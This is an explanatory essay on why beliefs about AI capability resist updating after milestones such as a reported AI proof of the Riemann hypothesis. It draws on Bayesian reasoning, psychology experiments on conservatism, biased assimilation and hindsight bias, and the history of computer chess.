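# Why expert and public beliefs about AI capability resist updating on milestones

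## Updating, milestones and moving the goalposts

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and until November 2026 it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and no human has read all of it (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The day after its release, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

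One unenthusiastic response was De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof is something people can share and understand, that it should give them insight, and that Claude's proof fails on all counts.

That may be a sound point about mathematics, but it may also be a way of discounting what a machine has just done. Reactions to AI in chess, Go and translation raise similar doubts. When an AI system reaches a goal that people thought required human intelligence, many of them revise their view of the goal and barely change their view of AI.

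A milestone is a publicly recognized achievement by an AI system that people had treated beforehand as a sign of capability. Most milestones matter as proxies, tasks that stand for a broader ability nobody can measure directly, as chess once stood for intelligence. Moving the goalposts means replacing a stated criterion with a harder one after a system has met it, without granting that meeting it was evidence of capability. People who grant this can adopt a harder test without moving the goalposts. Skeptics expect less of AI than most informed people do at the time, and enthusiasts expect more. Neither term implies that the person is wrong.

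### How far a result should move a belief

Updating means changing one's confidence in a claim in response to evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

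Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has some general ability, such as mathematical reasoning. The skeptic expects the system to pass a certain test with probability 0.9 if it has the ability and 0.3 if it does not, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the system passes, the skeptic's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. An enthusiast who starts at 80% and agrees about the test goes from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 70 percentage points to 67.

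Now suppose the skeptic thinks a system without the ability has an 85% chance of passing by a shortcut, such as matching the questions to similar ones it has seen. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, and a pass raises the skeptic's estimate that the system has the ability from 10% to only about 10.5%.

| | Before the test | Expected chance of a pass | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
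| Skeptic | 10% | 36% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Enthusiast | 80% | 78% | 92% | 36% |
| Skeptic who expects a shortcut | 10% | 86% | 10.5% | 6.9% |

As the second column of figures shows, a skeptic who really believed in the shortcut would have predicted the pass with more confidence than the enthusiast did. So when someone dismisses a result, we can check whether they forecast it. Hardly anyone forecast the Riemann hypothesis result. Right before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to about 2035, as Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

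If a skeptic first suggests that an AI system used a shortcut after it has passed a test, the suggestion is an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that can explain away a surprising result and so protect the main belief. Such assumptions are sometimes true, since test questions do leak. But the skeptic needs separate evidence of a leak, because being surprised by the result is not enough to show that one happened.

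### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

Before the test, the first skeptic can calculate that their belief has a 36% chance of rising to 25% and a 64% chance of falling to 1.6%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is 10%, which is where the skeptic began. In any consistent set of beliefs, today's forecast should likewise equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later. If that average were higher, one would already have reason to raise today's forecast.

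This still allows a person to predict the direction of their next revision, as Carlsmith (2023) shows in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, though people often think it doesn't. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. The 1% chance of falling to zero balances the 99% chance of gaining one percentage point.

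The principle does limit how likely a large rise in confidence can be. Confidence cannot fall below zero, so if there were more than a 1 in *x* chance of its growing *x*-fold, the average of the future forecasts would exceed today's. A person at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith found that he had broken this rule. In a report on AI risk, he had put 5% on catastrophe by 2070 and 65% on the relevant kind of advanced AI arriving by then. Together, these figures implied that if such a system arrived, he would feel about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. He expected to be far more frightened than that, so his 5% was already too low.

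Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters are under-reacting, updating in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. A forecaster who brings a date forward after every milestone should eventually learn to expect the next milestone. The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July 2026, then moved to 2035, which was still about nine years away.

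This evidence is only suggestive. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters on such sites don't update their old predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than the displayed one. Some sound beliefs also naturally drift over time. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay gives the example of someone who thinks a disaster will happen by 2050 or never, and who rightly lowers their estimate of its probability a little with each year that passes without one. Luck is also harder to rule out than it looks, because the history of AI has happened only once, so a thousand forecasters who all revised upward after the same ten milestones are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

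A better test is possible across many unrelated questions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how far a person's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls, and proves that the two are equal on average for someone who follows Bayes' rule. A person's beliefs have moved too much for what they learned if they swing back and forth and the person remains unsure, and too little if the person becomes very confident with hardly any movement.

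People can also overreact. Within days of the Riemann announcement, a prediction market on whether anyone would settle P versus NP before 2028 went from 5% to above 50%. (P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) The odds rose from 1:19 to better than 1:1, so traders were treating the news as at least 19 times likelier if a solution was near than if it wasn't. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but says 5% had been too low. This combination fits what Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

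### The AI effect and its origins

The AI effect is the tendency to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. AI researchers have complained about it for half a century, though some famous wordings of the complaint are less well sourced than one might expect.

O'Toole (2024) traced the idea that a task stops counting as AI once a computer can do it, in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The earliest version is from 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with saying that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The same year Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*,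 attributed the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

Tesler said that this was a misquotation. According to his CV, what he originally said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". That wording appears only in 2017 in O'Toole's list, so the earlier date relies on Tesler's own account.

People usually attribute the best-known version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", to John McCarthy, who gave the field its name. Later books take it from Vardi's 2012 magazine column *Artificial Intelligence*, which gives no source. O'Toole could trace the attribution only to October 2011, after McCarthy's death, whereas anonymous variants such as "If it works, it isn't AI" were around by 1984. McCarthy may have said it, but nobody has shown that he did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related complaint in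 *Wired* in 2002, that once people understand a system, they regard it as just computation.

The misquotation of Tesler matters because the two wordings make different claims. Hofstadter's version is about what gets called AI. Programs that do algebra and calculus began as AI research and later became part of the study of algorithms, and people can rename a field in this way without misjudging what its programs can do. Tesler's own version is about what people count as intelligence. He thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Hofstadter has argued much the same, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But Quotewise also attributes to him the line that each new step towards AI "merely reveals what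 real intelligence is not", which could be an admission of this bias or a report of something learned about intelligence.

### Three responses to a milestone

Someone who accepts that a milestone is real can raise their estimate of AI's capability. Yates (2026) does this without reservation in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expecting people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

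Another response is to decide that the milestone was a weaker proxy for intelligence than it had seemed. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people concluded that chess required less intelligence than they had thought. Mathematicians could respond similarly before November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as granting that until then one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI was solving just happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was harder to explain away because people had named it in advance as the warning sign.

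One can also change the definition of intelligence, or of some part of it, as De Toffoli and Duede do for proof. Under the older definition, a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This definition goes back about a century to David Hilbert, and Nesterov (2026) sets it out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A file that the proof checker Lean accepts is a proof in that sense, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many regard formal proof as the gold standard.

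People are often justified in trusting a proxy less after a machine passes it. Skill at chess was a fair sign of general intelligence as long as only humans played well, because in humans it comes with many other abilities. Nobody knew whether the same would be true of machines. People can therefore learn something about the test from a pass. Suppose the skeptic who starts at 10% is now unsure whether the test has a shortcut, and thinks a system without the ability is equally likely to have a 0.3 chance of passing (no shortcut) or a 0.85 chance (a shortcut). A pass should then raise the skeptic's belief in the ability from 10% to about 15%. It should also raise the suspicion of a shortcut, supposing the ability is absent, from 50% to 74%. Both changes follow from the same calculation, so it is an error to grow more suspicious of the test while leaving the estimate of AI at 10%. To keep it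 that low, the skeptic needs further evidence, such as the system failing at neighboring tasks that any human who passed could do.

Some objections to a milestone are not about capability. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics mainly objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. The group also doubts that any mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct. But it calls programs of this kind "instruments of power in scientific research" and wants democratic oversight of the companies that own them, which suggests that it takes the programs' capabilities seriously.

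### When the charge is too quick

People often say that "we keep moving the goalposts" on AI, but the charge applies only to someone who named a test and then dropped it. A writer in Scientific American quotes a friend who says that AI already has humanlike intelligence, since most people in 1995 would have said so if they could have seen today's systems. Perhaps they would have, but nobody in 1995 wrote that criterion down, and the people who now ask for more are often not the ones who set the earlier standards.

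*Summits and Goalposts* (2026), an essay by a university teacher, draws on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to distinguish honest revision from evasion. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe kept adding circles to the planets' paths to fit what they had already seen, and predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its Newtonian orbit, astronomers also added an unseen planet to their theory, but they calculated where it had to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. The essay's modern example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that grew out of François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each time AI systems caught up with one version, Chollet and colleagues published another and stated what it measured.

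The example is a good one, but it defends Chollet less fully than the essay implies. The third version of the test came out in March 2026, and AI systems scored under 1% on it. In November ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified a score of 100% by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on a setup adapted to that company's models. Announcing each goal in advance is honest, but it doesn't excuse anyone from raising their estimate of AI when a system reaches it, and a person could keep publishing new tests forever without raising that estimate.

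The essay also shows that a criterion can be honest even when someone states it late. While thinking about AI companions, a student with close friends known only online realized that they had always assumed such friends would meet if one traveled near the other. Nobody had said so before, but the student already held human friends to this standard and would have been hurt if one had come to town without saying anything.

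Three questions help to sort such cases:

1. Did anyone state the new criterion before the milestone?
2. Do its holders apply it to humans too?
3. Do they say what would now count?

De Toffoli and Duede mostly avoid moving the goalposts. McBurnett recounts that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had already asked colleagues, in a lecture that summer, to give less weight to being first with a proof and more to "proof digestion". He did so before the Riemann announcement, though well after AI had begun to solve notable problems. A human who handed in 17 million unreadable lines would also fail the new standard, as Claude did. The standard also implies that a machine could meet it with a proof that people can follow and learn from. The magazine that published the article goes further in its introduction and concludes that mathematics is "not under threat after all". That does not follow,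 because a better definition of proof may change what mathematicians value in Claude's result, but it gives them no reason to think Claude less able to produce the next one.

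## What experiments show about how people revise beliefs

In the 1960s, psychologists began measuring how much people revise their beliefs in response to evidence, and much of the early work used poker chips. A volunteer sees two bags, one with 700 red chips and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws a chip, puts it back, and repeats this until the volunteer has seen 8 red chips and 4 blue. The volunteer then estimates how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

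In one experiment, people are told that a bag is equally likely to hold 70% red chips and 30% blue, or the reverse. After seeing eight reds and four blues drawn with replacement, they typically put the chance that the bag is mostly red at 70% or 80%. The right answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four blues cancel four of the reds, and the other four reds bring the odds to about 30 to 1. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%.

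### Conservatism

Psychologists call this kind of under-reaction conservatism. Ward Edwards, who ran many of the experiments, summarized them in 1968 in *Conservatism in human information processing*. People changed their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the change Bayes' rule required, but they needed two to five observations to move as far as one should have moved them.

Edwards thought people understood what each chip meant on its own but made mistakes when combining them. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a similar failure with rare events, where people don't see that two weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and each of two independent signs is ten times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. The first sign raises the chance to about 9%, which is easy to dismiss,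 but the second raises it to about 50%.

Difficulty combining evidence can't fully explain conservatism, though. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that conservatism shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. Hardly any researchers tested whether that trend continued with very weak evidence. In earlier studies that showed people a single draw from one of two bags with reversed color proportions, the more common color always made up at least 60% of the bag.

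Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more spades and one with more diamonds, and showed them one card from a deck that a computer had picked at random. Some pairs of decks were almost identical, so the card gave almost no information about which deck had been picked. In others, about 95% of one deck was a single suit. Nearly everyone adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as only about two-thirds as informative. They switched from over-reacting to under-reacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. People under-reacted to strong cards even though they saw only one card and had no other evidence to combine it with.

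The researchers argue that people usually know whether news makes an outcome more or less likely, but know only roughly by how much. They therefore shift their estimate of its strength toward a moderate value, which makes them overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. The researchers found the same pattern among 500 basketball fans judging hypothetical games. The fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it has little bearing on who will win, and underreacted to one in the fourth. Betting markets and stock options showed similar behavior, so experience and real money don't eliminate the pattern.

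Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has some ability, then sees a result that is 20 times likelier if it does. The skeptic should raise that estimate to 69%. By the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the card experiment, someone who discounts strong evidence as the card players did would raise it to about 46%. That is well short of 69% but still a large increase, so the card experiment doesn't explain why anyone would stay near 10% after such a result.

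The theory also assumes that people are paying attention and know which way the evidence points. If they are unsure of the direction, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to stay close to their old belief and generally under-react. Many people are in roughly that position after an AI milestone, because they doubt that the result bears on intelligence at all. Other work makes their reaction harder to predict. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people over-react when their surroundings are complex, which surely describes AI. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* attributes the whole pattern to limited attention, and in its model the pattern can fail to hold when people neglect several features of the evidence at once.

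### Evidence people don't want

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied beliefs about capital punishment, which people care about more than which bag a chip came from. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each of these 48 students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They saw each study's result first, then its methods, some criticisms and the replies to them.

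Students who supported the death penalty rated the study that favored deterrence as better conducted than the other study, by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated the other study as better conducted, by 1.8 points. This tendency to judge evidence by whether it agrees with what one already thinks is called biased assimilation. After reading the same two studies, supporters reported being 1.5 points more in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against it.

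The resistance came from the details of each study, which gave students reasons to reject its findings. When they had seen only the bare results, both groups reported moving in the same direction, toward the death penalty after one study and away from it after the other. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points in its favor after reading that it deterred murder, but 0.9 points against it after reading that study's methods and criticisms.

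In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with the same materials and 118 people. They found the same pattern, with even larger reported changes. They concluded that the 1979 finding was reliable but that the original researchers had misread it. The 1979 study had no comparison group, because all the students saw the same mixture of evidence, and it relied on students to report how their own attitudes had changed. When asked about such a change, a person who strongly supports executions may just repeat that they support them. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they received.

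Other researchers had been narrowing the claim that evidence polarizes people for years. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found considerable biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarization in the attitude changes that people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent. So people do judge unwelcome studies more harshly, but they usually still move a little toward the findings. Someone who publicly criticizes an AI result may have updated on it more than their criticism suggests.

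In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that people sometimes discount such evidence because they want a particular conclusion. This wish, she wrote, affects which memories they search and which standards of proof they apply, a process she called motivated reasoning. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, coffee drinking made no such difference.

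Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only if they can build a case that would satisfy a reasonable onlooker. Her account fits the Stanford students, who resisted more once they had criticisms to use. It also suggests that people will dismiss a milestone more easily when the reports leave more to argue about, such as an unpublished method or a test that nobody else can run.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that many of the standard experiments can't separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe. A Republican and a Democrat who read the same study differ in both, and either difference could explain their reactions. Similarly, a mathematician who doubts a machine's proof may be protecting the profession's standing, or may have seen many announced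 proofs turn out to be wrong.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a way to reduce biased assimilation. They asked people to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced biased assimilation more than asking people to be fair and unbiased did. It is also easy to ask anyone who rejects an AI result whether they would have found the same fault in the test if the system had failed.

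### The backfire effect

Correcting people with unwelcome facts might strengthen their false beliefs. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a case in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They had 130 students read a mock news article in which President Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Some copies added that an official report had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely than conservatives who didn't to say that Iraq had had the weapons. This became known as the backfire effect, and the term spread far beyond political science, often in advice that arguing with people is pointless.

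The original evidence for the backfire effect was mixed. In a second study, of 197 people, the Iraq result did not reappear among conservatives as a whole, although a correction about tax cuts did backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose divisive claims, where they most expected the effect, and found no correction that backfired. On average, people moved toward the facts, including facts that embarrassed their own side.

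The two pairs of researchers then worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), in which they corrected false claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change.

That result looks much more like the usual reaction to an AI milestone than the backfire effect does. People accept that the machine won the game or proved the theorem, but their broader opinion of AI barely changes. Trump's supporters could reasonably react this way, since a voter can accept that a politician got a crime figure wrong and still have other reasons to vote for him. The same reaction is harder to excuse in someone who said beforehand that the fact would settle the broader question.

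### When resistance is reasonable

Every test of a belief also relies on side assumptions, so a surprising result could mean that either the belief or an assumption is wrong. In *How to never be wrong* (2019), the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman argued that a perfectly rational person will often blame the assumption, and that much behavior that looks stubborn may come from sound reasoning about such assumptions.

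Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that a system can't reason mathematically and, independently, 70% sure that a certain test is sound, meaning that no system without the ability can pass it. For simplicity, assume that a system with the ability always passes and that every system passes an unsound test. Out of 100 equally likely situations, 63 combine a sound test with a system that can't reason, and a pass rules those out. The system can't reason in 27 of the remaining 37. After a pass, the skeptic's confidence that the system can't reason should therefore fall only from 90% to 73%, while confidence in the test should fall from 70% to 19%.

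When an AI system passes a test, a skeptic who was already less sure of the test than of their view of AI can reasonably respond mostly by doubting the test. This looks very much like moving the goalposts. An enthusiast can reason in the same way after a failure, by supposing that the testers set the system up badly.

Explaining away a passed test becomes less effective with repetition, provided that the tests are different enough for each to need its own excuse. If one flaw could invalidate all of them, such as a leak of every question, the skeptic learns nothing from further passes.

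| Tests passed | Skeptic's confidence that the system can't reason, if each test might have its own flaw | The same, if one flaw would spoil every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 7% | 73% |

Two honest skeptics can therefore watch the same four milestones and end up at 7% and 73%. They disagree about whether a single excuse could explain away all four, and a test designed to rule out that excuse would do more to settle the disagreement than a fifth test like the others.

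Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp proved in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that two people can respond to the same evidence by revising their beliefs in opposite directions without either making a mistake. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and no other question affects how they interpret it, it must move their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when the meaning of the evidence depends on another question they disagree about.

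In a hypothetical case, a company makes a spectacular announcement about its new system. Two observers agree that an honest company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the system had the claimed ability and 0.1 if it didn't. They agree that a company given to hype would make it with probability 0.5 if the system had the ability, since it might let customers find out for themselves, and 0.9 if the system didn't and the company needed the attention. The first observer is 90% sure that the company is honest, and the second is 90% sure that it hypes. If the first starts out 60% confident that the system has the ability and the second 40%, the announcement should move them to 88% and 31%. More announcements of the same kind won't bring their estimates closer, but an independent test might.

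Jern and colleagues applied this analysis to older studies of polarization and ran their own experiment, in which people's beliefs tended to shift in the directions the theory predicted. Some of what the Stanford students did can be defended on similar grounds. If a person has good reason to think that executions deter murder, a study finding the opposite is more likely to contain a mistake.

This defense justifies a person losing less confidence when a study contradicts their view, but it doesn't justify expecting a balanced set of studies to make them more confident. The rule about today's and tomorrow's forecasts implies that someone who knows they will become more confident whatever they read should already be more confident, or should read differently.

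### What people say afterwards

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes the results of about two decades spent collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In some of the exercises, experts said in advance how likely various outcomes were if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was. These answers determined how much each outcome should change their confidence in their own view. Once the outcomes were known, experts whose forecasts had come true mostly raised their confidence by as much as their own figures required, but those whose forecasts had failed lowered it by much less than they should have.

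Tetlock sorted experts' reasons for keeping their beliefs after a failed forecast into seven kinds. Some experts said the predicted outcome had almost happened. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, argued that the plotters of the August 1991 coup might have saved it had they been more resolute and less drunk. Others said that the forecast was wrong only on timing and would eventually come true, that the conditions they had attached to it were never met, or that a shock from outside their field had upset things. Some said politics is too unpredictable for any one forecast to count. Others defended the error as the right one to make because the opposite error would have been more dangerous. The seventh reason was that unlikely things sometimes happen.

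Tetlock accepts that any of these explanations can be true. The coup, for example, might well have succeeded. But as a group they look like excuses, because experts used them mainly after their forecasts failed. If forecasters deserve some credit for being nearly right, they should also lose some for being nearly wrong, yet hardly anyone whose forecast had come true volunteered that it had almost failed.

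The defense that a forecast was wrong only about timing deserves particular suspicion in debates about AI, because both enthusiasts and skeptics can use it. An enthusiast whose predicted date has passed can say that the breakthrough is merely late. A skeptic who said that machines would not do something for 50 years, and saw them do it in five, can say that the real limits will show up later. Such a claim can be tested only if the person making it gives a new date and says what they will conclude if that date passes too.

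People are also bad at remembering what they expected. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some of them which of four possible endings had happened, varying the answer from group to group, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. People rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, whichever one it was, an effect known as hindsight bias. They also picked out different facts as important depending on the ending they were given, and most didn't notice that it had influenced them.

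The same year, in *"I knew it would happen"*, he and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of forecasts they had actually made. Students had estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked later to recall their estimates, the students tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

Hindsight bias has replicated better than most findings of its age. Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found a real but modest effect. Some of the effect is ordinary learning, since an outcome is evidence about what caused it, but that doesn't justify misremembering one's own forecast.

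People should revise their beliefs about AI when a milestone surprises them, but hindsight bias makes the result seem expected. A skeptic who gave a system only a one-in-three chance of passing a test might later think it had always been likely to pass, because the test was a matter of pattern matching. The skeptic would then sincerely say there was nothing to learn from the result. Only a forecast written down before the test could show that the skeptic had expected the system to fail.

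### Experiments on beliefs about AI

Most laboratory work on AI and belief measures how far people revise their beliefs after receiving advice from an AI system. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans a long series of photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's judgment, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their answers. Participants who were already nearly certain hardly changed their answers when the assistant agreed with them. When it contradicted them, they changed their answers more than participants who had been unsure.

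The usual models of updating predict the opposite. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a person from 50% to 80%, but from 2% to only about 8%. The participants' near-certainty may have been shallow, since they formed it by glancing at a photograph. Still, extreme confidence alone evidently doesn't make a belief immovable. Professionals may be harder to shift. Kovach and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave an AI system's advice too little weight relative to their own first opinion.

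In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how 240 American adults revised their beliefs about an AI system while using it for three tasks. Participants saw what looked like a single AI assistant, but its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to rely on the assistant, saw whether it had been right, and estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

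To judge the answers, the researchers needed to know how far each person ought to have moved. Before each task they asked participants for their current belief, and what they would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out right, or wrong. A person at 60% who says that one right answer would take them to about 64% is treating the 60% as if it rested on ten earlier observations. That number then fixes how far they should move in every later round:

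*belief = (starting belief × imagined observations + right answers) ÷ (imagined observations + all answers)*

Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half the required amount. The slope was 0.52, where 1 would have meant full updating, and it was 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules about whose answers to include. The required amount came largely from participants' own replies, so the slope partly measures how far they fell short of what they had said they would do. Tetlock's experts fell short in a similar way, but these participants had no reputations to protect and had held their beliefs for only a few minutes.

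Beliefs also carried over from task to task. A person who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 by another method. Biswas and colleagues count this as a departure from rationality, because the assistant's skill at grammar had no bearing on its skill with pictures. But the participants couldn't know that, and among people and many real AI systems, ability at one task is some evidence of ability at another. The finding more usefully suggests that people keep a general impression of "the AI" and adjust it only partly for each task. They form part of that impression before seeing any evidence. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, people's opening estimates were about 8 points higher.

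In August 2026 Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju published *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the same 7,200 rounds. In 67.3% of rounds, participants gave exactly the same number as before. Counting only the rounds in which the number changed, the slope rose to 0.95. So although participants moved half as far as they should have on average, few actually moved by that amount. Mostly, they either left the slider alone or moved it by about the right amount.

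Both parts of that result could be misleading. People may change their minds without changing their reported estimate. By the tenth round, a person at 60% whose initial belief had the weight of ten observations should rise by only 2 points after a right answer, and anyone who thinks in round numbers would leave the slider where it was. The figure of 0.95 is also hard to interpret, because it comes only from rounds in which people changed their estimates. If people save up several small changes and report them together, each reported change will look larger than the latest answer justified.

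Rounding probably doesn't fully explain the flat reports either. Participants who never changed their estimates in any of the 30 rounds saw answers that were, on average, just as surprising as those everyone else saw. Their estimates were about 30 percentage points from the assistant's true accuracy at both the start and end of each task. Participants who changed their estimates at least once also started about 30 points away, but finished 21 points away. Neither knowledge of AI nor general trust in automation clearly predicted whose estimates would stay the same. The best predictor of a change in a given round was how far the assistant's result differed from what the participant had expected.

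Ten rounds of trip planning are weak evidence about decades of argument over AI. The participants learned the right answer every time, whereas people who argue about a milestone often disagree about what it was evidence for. The participants had also published nothing on the subject and had no colleagues to face. They reported their beliefs on a slider, but most people may never have put their opinion about AI as a number.

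In the short tasks, people under-react even when they have no pride or livelihood at stake, so a slow response to a milestone is weak evidence of bad faith. Under-reaction of this kind delays a change of mind but doesn't by itself prevent it. If milestones are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who updates fully needs four of them to go from 10% to 90%, and someone who gives each one half its proper weight needs eight.

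A person whose beliefs don't change at all over ten rounds may still be keeping count of the milestones, in which case they will change their mind late and all at once. Or they may dismiss each milestone as too small to matter and then forget it, in which case no number of milestones will be enough. Ten rounds are too few to tell which, but the history of AI is much longer.

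## Chess: from Simon's forecast to Deep Blue

Decades before a champion chess program existed, several people wrote down what one would prove, so chess is a good test of who changed their standards afterwards. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950 article, the first on programming a computer to play chess. Shannon wrote that people generally believe chess requires thinking, so a solution would force us either to admit that machines can think or to restrict our concept of thinking further.

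### What chess was supposed to prove

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, believed in 1957 that some machines could already think. In a talk that year, published with Allen Newell in 1958, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new theorem. His evidence included one computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that knew the rudiments of chess (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Ensmenger quotes Simon's view that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

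The forecast took 40 years to come true instead of ten. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (The Spokesman-Review, February 1996), Simon admitted he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people. He had expected them to search selectively, as human players do. Yet in a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Like some of Tetlock's experts, he treated the forecast as wrong only on timing, although he had also been wrong about the method.

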